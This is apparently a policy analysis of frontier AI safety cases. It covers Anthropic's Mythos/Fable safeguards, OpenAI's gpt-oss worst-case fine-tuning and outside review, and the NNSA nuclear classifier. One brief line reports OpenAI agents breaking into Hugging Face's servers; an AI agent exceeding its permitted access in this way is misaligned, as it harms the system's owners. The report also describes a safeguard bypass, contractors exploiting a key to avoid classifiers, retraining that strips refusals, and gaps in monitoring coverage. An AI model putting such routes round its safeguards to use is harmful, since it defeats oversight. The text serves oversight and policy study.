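### A close call and a changed threshold

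Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It considered the model close to the threshold and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It also found that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Those statements are consistent only because of how the company words the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such actors. Mythos 5 would seem to have crossed that earlier threshold. The new wording has a sensible purpose, since almost any good research tool gives expert teams some help. But it also puts the threshold above a model that was about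 to be released. The limitations that kept Mythos 5 below the new threshold are mostly ones that a skilled team could correct, so they are good evidence that the model can't replace an expert but weaker evidence that it won't help one.

The burden of proof had also shifted back since Opus 4, when failing to rule out a dangerous ability was enough to trigger the next level of protection. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to CB-2, a model near the threshold would have triggered those protections too.

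Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic added extra classifiers to Fable 5, the public version, that pass biology requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, these classifiers caught almost every biology query. Anthropic explained that it is difficult to block only the harmful requests because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The safeguard is strong and fairly simple to argue for in a safety case, since a user who triggers it gets no more biological help than the older model already gave.

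Security against theft did not improve to the same extent. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 controls, which were never designed to stop a determined state, even though states are among the most likely of the well-resourced actors that CB-2 covers. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that such a state could have a "significant chance" of accessing the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The company doesn't believe such states are prioritizing this, and says the risk is no higher than for other models on the market. It rates the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

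Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Outsiders contributed a good deal of the evidence, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and drew the overall conclusions from them.

### Fable 5 is suspended and restored

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after a reported bypass of its safeguards and a directive from the US government. It later restored access with a new classifier.

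In safety-case terms, a working bypass is a defeater that has occurred. Anthropic could withdraw the model in response because the weights were still on computers it controlled. Because of the directive, the episode is weak evidence of whether the company would have acted as firmly on its own. A new classifier also needs new evidence, because test results for the old safeguards no longer describe the system people are using, and blocking the reported bypass shows only that this one method has stopped working.

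### The route that was missing from the list

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a problem with the original ASL-3 argument. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic from the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, often without checks that could have stopped even a CB-1 attacker. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the slower monitoring could not catch anything either.

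None of the seven routes in the 2025 argument describes what happened on the contractors' platform. The closest is the abuse of a trusted customer's exemption, but Anthropic vetted those customers itself. Anthropic had also promised to keep checking that its safeguards were consistent across its products, but this did not cover the platform, which was not a product. The classifier tests were irrelevant to this traffic because the classifiers were off.

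Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and other users of the platform had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did little harm, though this depends on how many dangerous conversations the model failed to flag. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were more likely than it had thought, and raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low.

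A second failure was closer to something the company had foreseen. In April 2026 an outsider reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without any blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the report, which supports its claim to respond quickly. But a quick response depends on someone noticing the problem, and Anthropic learned of this one from the outsider.

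An outside reviewer might have asked earlier which traffic the classifiers did not cover. Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an external review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The trust did not request one for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) suggests that the trust should "at minimum" request one next time.

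Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents, asked it to review a draft, and published its criticisms. One was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. This resembles a deference argument, except that the adviser was one of the systems being assessed.

The next system card, from September 2026, covered Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

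## OpenAI's gpt-oss model and its outside reviewers

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because it still controlled the weights. OpenAI gave up that option on 5 August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals or make them better at causing harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

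None of the safeguards that a company runs around its own model apply once the weights are published or stolen. A safety case for published weights therefore has to rely on an inability argument, which must cover the most dangerous version anyone could make from them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make that version itself.

### The worst-case study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b for harm, as an attacker might, and measured how capable it became. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released model refused harmful requests, which is of little use for judging a model that people can retrain.

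OpenAI used that ceiling to support two claims. The first is that even after retraining, the model stays below "High", the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. The second claim is that releasing gpt-oss does not significantly advance what people can already do with other open-weight models.

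The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the UK institute's novice with less than $30,000, and needs to be, because one skilled person could retrain the model and post the result online for any novice to download.

OpenAI made one retrained version for biology and another for cyberattacks. It compared them with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High. For biology, it also included three open-weight models from Chinese developers in the comparison: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

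| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about the stages of creating a threat | Above | Below o3; no clear difference from the open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the experts' consensus | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Below | Below o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
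| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Below the 80th-percentile expert | Below o3; significantly above the open models |

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also advised Anthropic, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison, so the results support the absolute claim but not the relative one. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where none of them completed an attack unaided.

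Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the cyber failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, rather than to ignorance of hacking. The scores are therefore a less reliable upper limit on the model's cyber ability than they appear, because other people can spend years building better scaffolding around the same weights, and the researchers admit that theirs was fairly simple. Buhl and colleagues propose a new safety case as the remedy, but it could not take the weights back from people who already have them.

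Filtering the training data is one protection that survives publication of the weights, because the model never learns the removed material. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving had helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. They found no substantial difference in biology performance. X in the York diagram therefore seems to have been close to zero here, although comparing two different models is a rough way to measure it.

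### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the data and tasks, and an hour to question the researchers. The draft's preliminary results and the accompanying test transcripts were for a retrained o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after the review, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

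METR (2025) describes its remit as intentionally narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and either help draw out dangerous abilities or add tests. OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities overall or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it chose a review of its method over independent testing because few organisations outside the major AI companies could run experiments on this scale. That is a fair reason. Once the weights were public, anyone with the means could repeat the experiment, which they could not do with a closed model. But nobody could withdraw the model if they found that its maximum capability was higher than OpenAI had measured.

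### What OpenAI adopted and declined

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI did with them is as follows:

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities more fully | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

That makes 8 of 17, although METR reports that OpenAI claimed 9. The difference is probably an urgent request for clear criteria, which METR counts as only partly addressed. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI reports 22 recommendations, of which it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. (METR's figures would leave the other reviewers with five recommendations, six of them urgent, so OpenAI presumably merged some that overlapped.)

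In response to the advice, OpenAI strengthened the retraining where the model was weakest, stated what resources it assumed attackers would have, and separated questions the model refused from questions it could not answer. It also corrected ProtocolQA, which had made models look more capable than they were, and reran every model on the new version.

Reviewers had also asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, so OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that had never been online. On this test, gpt-oss beat the other open models most clearly, with or without retraining. The reviewers' advice produced the best evidence against OpenAI's claim about how gpt-oss compares with those models. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. That conclusion is defensible across all four tests, but harder to defend for someone who thinks novices mainly lack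 hands-on troubleshooting skill.

OpenAI published its reasons for declining three recommendations, all of them urgent:

- Reviewers wanted it to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from rerunning the rest.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds, since it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.
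- They proposed a comparison that counted closed models' refusals as failures. OpenAI said these models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions that made up most of its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining METR's other recommendations, but the public cannot see them.

### The criteria that METR could not check

METR's most important request was for OpenAI to say exactly what a model would have to do to count as High. OpenAI had placed o3 below High even though it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, missing it only on ProtocolQA, so ProtocolQA seemed to matter a great deal. OpenAI described a holistic judgement, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

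Outsiders can check the weaker of OpenAI's two claims by downloading gpt-oss and its rivals and comparing them. The stronger claim depends on how far the retrained model was from High, which nobody outside the company can tell. The fact that it scored below o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI assessed o3 correctly.

OpenAI also made the decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviewed the testing and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), this group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides.

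METR published its account in October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. The removed passage concerned OpenAI's response on the thresholds. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

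The record of the outside review is unusually detailed, and more useful than the standard sentence in a system card about consulting experts. It is evidence that OpenAI measured the upper limit of the model's capabilities with some care, but it does not amount to outside approval of the release, which nobody asked the reviewers to give.

### Little added risk and low risk

The claim that gpt-oss adds little risk is weaker than the claim that its risk is low, because it could be true even if the models already available were extremely dangerous. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so it doesn't know how dangerous retraining could make them.

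OpenAI compared a retrained gpt-oss with unmodified rivals, which makes the comparison cautious in one respect. If an unmodified rival scores about as well as the retrained gpt-oss, the rival is probably at least as capable. But OpenAI finds only that "one or more" open models come close on most tests, and it is not always the same one. An attacker could switch between models, so counting several is not unreasonable, though switching is less convenient than using one model that does everything. Test scores also leave out practical differences such as hardware requirements. The larger gpt-oss runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which could matter to an attacker who wants to work privately and cheaply.

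The comparison also depends on when it is made. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as its main open-weight rival, and SecureBio found that a retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with the retrained model. Their release strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. In principle, a developer whose model looks too far ahead could wait for rivals to catch up before releasing it.

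If developers judge each release only by how much risk it adds to existing open models, small increases can add up to serious danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 50 on some test marks serious danger, the best open model scores 40, and everyone considers a gain of 3 points insignificant. After four releases that each add 3 points, the best score is 52, yet every developer can truthfully say that its model added little, including the one whose model passed 50. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as added risk. OpenAI's High threshold should prevent this buildup because its baseline is fixed in 2021.

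Defenders of release usually reply that withholding a model achieves little once equivalents exist. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss in August 2025, someone who wanted to misuse it could have downloaded Kimi K2 instead, while researchers and companies that need to run a model on their own computers would have lost a good option. For a single release, this argument seems right only if the available models really are equivalent, and TroubleshootingBench gives reason to doubt that they fully were. The argument also can't justify a release by the leading developer, whose model has no equivalents.

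 It also cannot help whichever developer is ahead, since the leader has no equivalents to point to.

OpenAI's framework says the company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It did not need this clause for gpt-oss because it had placed the model below the framework's High threshold.

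### Options between open and closed

A developer that is unsure about its ceiling has options between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), published six days before gpt-oss, proposes tiers of release in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that this is safe. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model is above a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

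The sandbox is the easier of these to defend in a safety case, because the developer can still shut it down. Vetted downloads depend on every recipient keeping the weights secure, and one leak would make them available to anyone. Licence terms are an even weaker safeguard. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

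Tiers also work poorly if only some developers adopt them. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extra protections for Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's open release of an updated R1, which they say scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the example is better evidence that developers' practices are inconsistent than that the two models are equally dangerous.

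### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The baseline has kept rising. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, has since released Kimi K3. The company says the new model trails the best closed models overall but beats some in certain categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. If they are comparable in biology too, some downloadable models may be near the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI add protections to their own. A new open-weight model could then pass a test that compares it with existing open-weight models and still be above OpenAI's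 High threshold. Guerra also cautions that it is hard to test how much a model helps with an attack from beginning to end.

Policymakers have not settled on a response. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged them not to prohibit open weights, while accepting that these models carry "real and distinct risks". Anthropic did not sign. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. For example, CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed ones had misclassified the work as an attack. However, Anthropic detected and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, which it could not have done if those users had been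 running a downloaded model on their own computers.

RAND (2026) recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including safeguards for open models, managed access to sensitive systems and wider screening of customers who buy biological materials. Screening still works when no one can control the attacker's model, so it matters more as open models improve. But the developer of an open-weight model does not run the screening. RAND also finds that several of the nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

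## The US nuclear security agency and Anthropic's nuclear classifier

METR could not check how OpenAI defined its High threshold because the company kept the definition private. With nuclear weapons, governments hold many of the important secrets, so the developer lacks information too. Officials who know which questions are dangerous may not be allowed to tell an engineer without a security clearance. The developer has to protect its users' privacy, so it can't simply hand over their conversations for officials to label.

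In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, announced a partial solution. They had built a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, without either side having to reveal its secrets to the other.

### From secret testing to a classifier

NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic describes what came next:

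1. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless.
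4. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations.

The artificial prompts solved the privacy problem, but they could only reflect what NNSA was willing to reveal. If a dangerous line of questioning was too sensitive to list, it is probably missing from both the classifier and the test, and even a perfect score would not reveal the gap. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies anticipated part of this problem in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs* (2024), where he points out that a developer has to identify all the kinds of problematic output before it can train a classifier on examples of them. He also warns that questions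 in less widely spoken languages may get through.

Anthropic's account includes no findings from the red-teaming, so the public doesn't know how much Claude could have helped someone build a nuclear weapon. A safety case could therefore cite the classifier as evidence about controls, but not as evidence that Claude is unable to help.

### What the test figures show

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

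Anthropic does not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but its error rates allow an estimate. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were just over 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about a dozen.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were nearly 4%, a test of this size would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts. If it refined the classifier on the same prompts it used for the final test, the figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

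Results were less clear-cut on real conversations than on artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gives no detection rate for live use, and an attacker would presumably disguise the question better.

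### When almost every question is innocent

The chance that a flagged conversation is really harmful depends on how common harmful conversations are. If *b* is the harmful share of all nuclear conversations, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

*P*(harmful | flagged) = *d* *b* / (*d* *b* + *f* (1 − *b*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a million conversations about nuclear topics in a month and 100 of them are harmful. At the published detection rate, the classifier catches about 95. The number of innocent people it flags depends on *f*:

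| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

The first row uses roughly the highest false-positive rate consistent with the test. In the test, where 73% of the prompts were harmful, about 99% of the flags raised by a classifier with that rate would still be correct. The classifier is equally good in live use, but there are far more innocent conversations for it to flag by mistake.

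At a 1% false alarm rate, staff who spent five minutes on each flagged conversation would need over 800 hours a month, the work of about five people. If the company blocked flagged conversations automatically, it would turn away 10,000 innocent users to stop 95 guilty ones. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms but would usually miss more harmful conversations.

A second check can make flags much more accurate. Anthropic uses one in its newer general-purpose classifiers. The first stage takes little compute and can raise more false alarms, because it passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate model instead of refusing them. In the invented example, suppose the second stage clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. With a first-stage false-alarm rate of 1%, about 100 innocent conversations and 90 harmful ones remain flagged. Nearly half the flags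 are now correct, but the system misses ten harmful conversations instead of five.

The classifier also misses any harmful conversations in traffic it doesn't monitor. In August 2025 Anthropic called it an "experimental addition" and did not say what percentage of traffic it covered. If it covered a tenth, it would have caught fewer than 10% of harmful conversations, however well it did in the test.

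### Who could check the argument

The public can be fairly confident from the published account that the classifier recognises clear examples of what NNSA put on its list. That is useful, but it falls far short of showing that Claude poses little nuclear risk. The public has to trust NNSA that the list is good and Anthropic that the classifier works on real traffic.

A regulator could find out much more without learning any nuclear secrets. It could ask what share of traffic the classifier monitors, how many conversations it flags each month, how many of those turn out to be harmful, and what Anthropic does about them. The answers would largely show how common false alarms are. Missed cases are harder to count because they are so rare. In the invented example, someone would have to read about 200,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one harmful conversation that the classifier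 had missed.

Reviewers with security clearances could compare the list with what NNSA left off it and test the classifier with secret questions in a secure room. Only they could judge whether the omissions matter. But they would know little about how well the classifier works in live use unless Anthropic also let them see real conversations.

NNSA has the clearances, but it wrote the indicators and also checked the results, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar objection to a June 2026 executive order on testing models' hacking abilities, under which the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities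 and don't depend on AI companies for money. The same arrangement could work for nuclear risks, although these centres work for the government, so they are more independent of the developers than of the agencies.

A reviewer with a security clearance could publish a signed conclusion and a few totals, such as how many secret questions the classifier flagged. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would know what the reviewer had tested.

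### Who draws the line

Stewart offers a reasonable way to separate education from weapons help. He thinks it would usually be disproportionate to stop a model from outlining how a production process works, because books and websites probably cover that already. He is more concerned about a model that diagnoses a user's specific technical problems, writes simulation code or designs parts. He also notes that giving foreign nationals technical help with weapons-related technology could breach export-control law, which may settle some cases.

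NNSA's indicators may be similar, but they aren't public. NNSA supplied the expertise for deciding what the classifier should flag, while Anthropic built the classifier and runs it. The only published method for settling disagreements is the feedback cycle, in which NNSA comments on the labels and Anthropic refines the classifier. Neither says whose view would prevail if they still disagreed. Because the partnership is voluntary, Anthropic presumably makes the final decision about its own product.

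Live conversations already seem to be handled this way. Anthropic itself decided that the flagged conversations about the Middle East were harmless, and its account mentions no way for a user to appeal. Stewart suggests letting carefully vetted groups bypass a classifier, which can otherwise hinder researchers who study how to stop weapons from spreading. Somebody would then have to decide who qualifies, as with Anthropic's exemptions for biology.

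### Government testing in 2026

NNSA is one of several US agencies involved in testing AI models. The main civilian one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press story from November 2026, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reports that the agency has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reports that the agency has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August.

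Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the government to alter or play down findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are possible, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened.

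Some of its work still reaches the public through a partner. Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 models tested often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on the model's own judgement to decide which questions it should answer. Scale also presents DualChem as a measure of uplift for novices, though models' scores alone can't establish uplift.

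The White House has concentrated on AI models' hacking abilities, and in August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the tests require.

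For chemical weapons, the body with the most relevant expertise is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international organisation that oversees the treaty banning them. In March 2026, its advisers concluded in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* that AI could reduce the expertise and time someone needs to design or modify toxic chemicals. They also expect automated laboratories to change the traditional signs of a weapons programme, partly because these laboratories depend less on skilled people.

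The OPCW's advisers want it to develop indicators of AI misuse and share them with its 193 member states. The indicators would resemble NNSA's list, but they would go to governments, while companies hold the conversations in which misuse might appear. They would probably also have to be less specific than a list NNSA gives to a single company, because so many states could read them.

### Private arms control

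Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, argues that AI companies are building their own arms control system without answering to anyone outside. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly posted a similar job. Sofi compares these employees to international weapons inspectors, but inspectors work under treaties and answer to governments, while a company's weapons experts answer to managers who can overrule or dismiss them. The OPCW can't make a company share its test results or consult it before a release.

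Sofi also uses Anthropic's own reasons for dropping its pause pledge against the company. He argues that if one company's restraint achieves little, only rules that apply to everyone will last. He wants the law to require every developer to submit its CBRN evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

The nuclear classifier partly answers this criticism. Sofi says that the companies' weapons experts have no counterparts in government with comparable technical depth. That is hard to accept for nuclear weapons, because NNSA tested the models, wrote the indicators and checked the labels. Anthropic also offered to share the approach with other developers. Leaving Claude without a nuclear classifier until Congress passed a law would have been a poor choice.

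Expert help does not by itself make a company accountable. Nothing in the published account suggests that NNSA could have stopped a release, or could stop Anthropic from switching the classifier off. Other companies can use the approach "if they choose", so those that most need it may not use it. Sofi is right about this, and the argument is stronger for chemical weapons, because companies have published no comparable partnership with the OPCW.

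His remedy would help most if the outside body also had to publish something, because a government can be as hard to check as a company, as the secret hacking standard and the silence at CAISSI show. The EU's Code of Practice already does part of what he proposes, since signatories must justify their models' systemic risks to the AI Office. But the AI Office would presumably be no more able than Anthropic to know what NNSA left off its list.

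## Chatbots on military and government networks

NNSA could help Anthropic without revealing its secrets because the agency chose what to put on its list. Soldiers and officials who use a commercial chatbot at work have less control over what they reveal, since their questions and files may contain secrets. This risk to operational security exists even if the model answers every question correctly and harmlessly.

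### What runs where

GenAI.mil is the US military's internal site for commercial AI assistants. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) said that more than 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the site by then.

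The Department of Defense assigns each cloud system an "Impact Level", which determines what data it may hold. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes the two highest levels.

| Impact Level | Data allowed | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sensitive but unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok, through GenAI.mil |
| 6 | Classified up to secret | Agreements with eight companies |
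| 7 | Highly restricted | Agreements with the same eight |

The eight companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from May 2026, gives no model names or starting dates, so outsiders can't tell from it which assistants already work on classified networks. An agreement may come long before a working service. Soon after GenAI.mil opened, the department announced its deal for Grok in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, but users didn't get access to Grok until the end of August.

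Claude is on none of these networks. Anthropic wanted contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, an appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September 2026, although a California court had sided with Anthropic on broader restrictions a month earlier, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using the company's products. The dispute was about permitted uses, not whether Claude leaks secrets.

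The list will probably change soon. The Pentagon's AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November, plans to add more models to GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

### The five steps, applied to a chatbot

The US military treats operational security as a five-step process, whereas Amazon's study used the phrase for an attacker's efforts to avoid detection. *Joint Publication 3-13.3* (2012), a joint doctrine manual, describes each step and lists questions for planners to ask when they analyse threats, analyse vulnerabilities and assess risk. A hypothetical example illustrates how the steps apply to a chatbot. A battalion is about to go abroad in secret, and its staff use a chatbot on the unclassified network for their paperwork.

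Planners start by identifying critical information, the facts an adversary would need to act against the mission. For the battalion, these include the destination, the port and the date. The Department of Defense's *DoD Operations Security (OPSEC) Program Manual* (2008) suggests working out what an adversary would ask, because the answers are the critical information. It adds that administrative staff may hold some of this information, which matters because ChatGPT Mil is meant for routine work such as planning, logistics and administration. A filter could check the chatbot's answers against the list of critical information, but the list would then also have to be on the unclassified network. NNSA solved a similar problem by writing its nuclear indicators at a level Anthropic's team could see.

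Next, they analyse threats by asking who the adversary is, what it wants, what it already knows, how it collects information and who might share information with it. For a chatbot, the adversary might be a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the stored conversations, an insider who can read them, or someone with a stolen account. Even prompts that contain no secrets could interest an adversary. Defense Daily's *An Emerging Risk* argues that, taken together, such prompts reveal how American leaders think about security problems.

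The third step is to analyse vulnerabilities. Under the joint doctrine, a vulnerability exists only if the adversary can collect the information, interpret it correctly and act on it in time. The battalion's planners need to trace everywhere the text its staff enter might go. At GenAI.mil's launch, the Department of War said Gemini would ground its answers in Google Search. If a clerk asked about winter conditions at a foreign port, planners would want to know which search terms leave the secure system and who can record them. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that users can now get a first, second and third opinion. Each extra opinion puts the question into another company's software, although all three products meet the same Impact Level.

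Planners then assess the risk by comparing how much a countermeasure would harm the mission with how much harm an adversary could do without it. For example, turning off web search might keep the battalion's destination secret but make answers less reliable. Under the doctrine, planners should not use a countermeasure that would do more harm than the adversary could, but the commander has to approve that decision. This is quite close to the British ALARP test, except that the harm from the countermeasure doesn't have to be grossly out of proportion.

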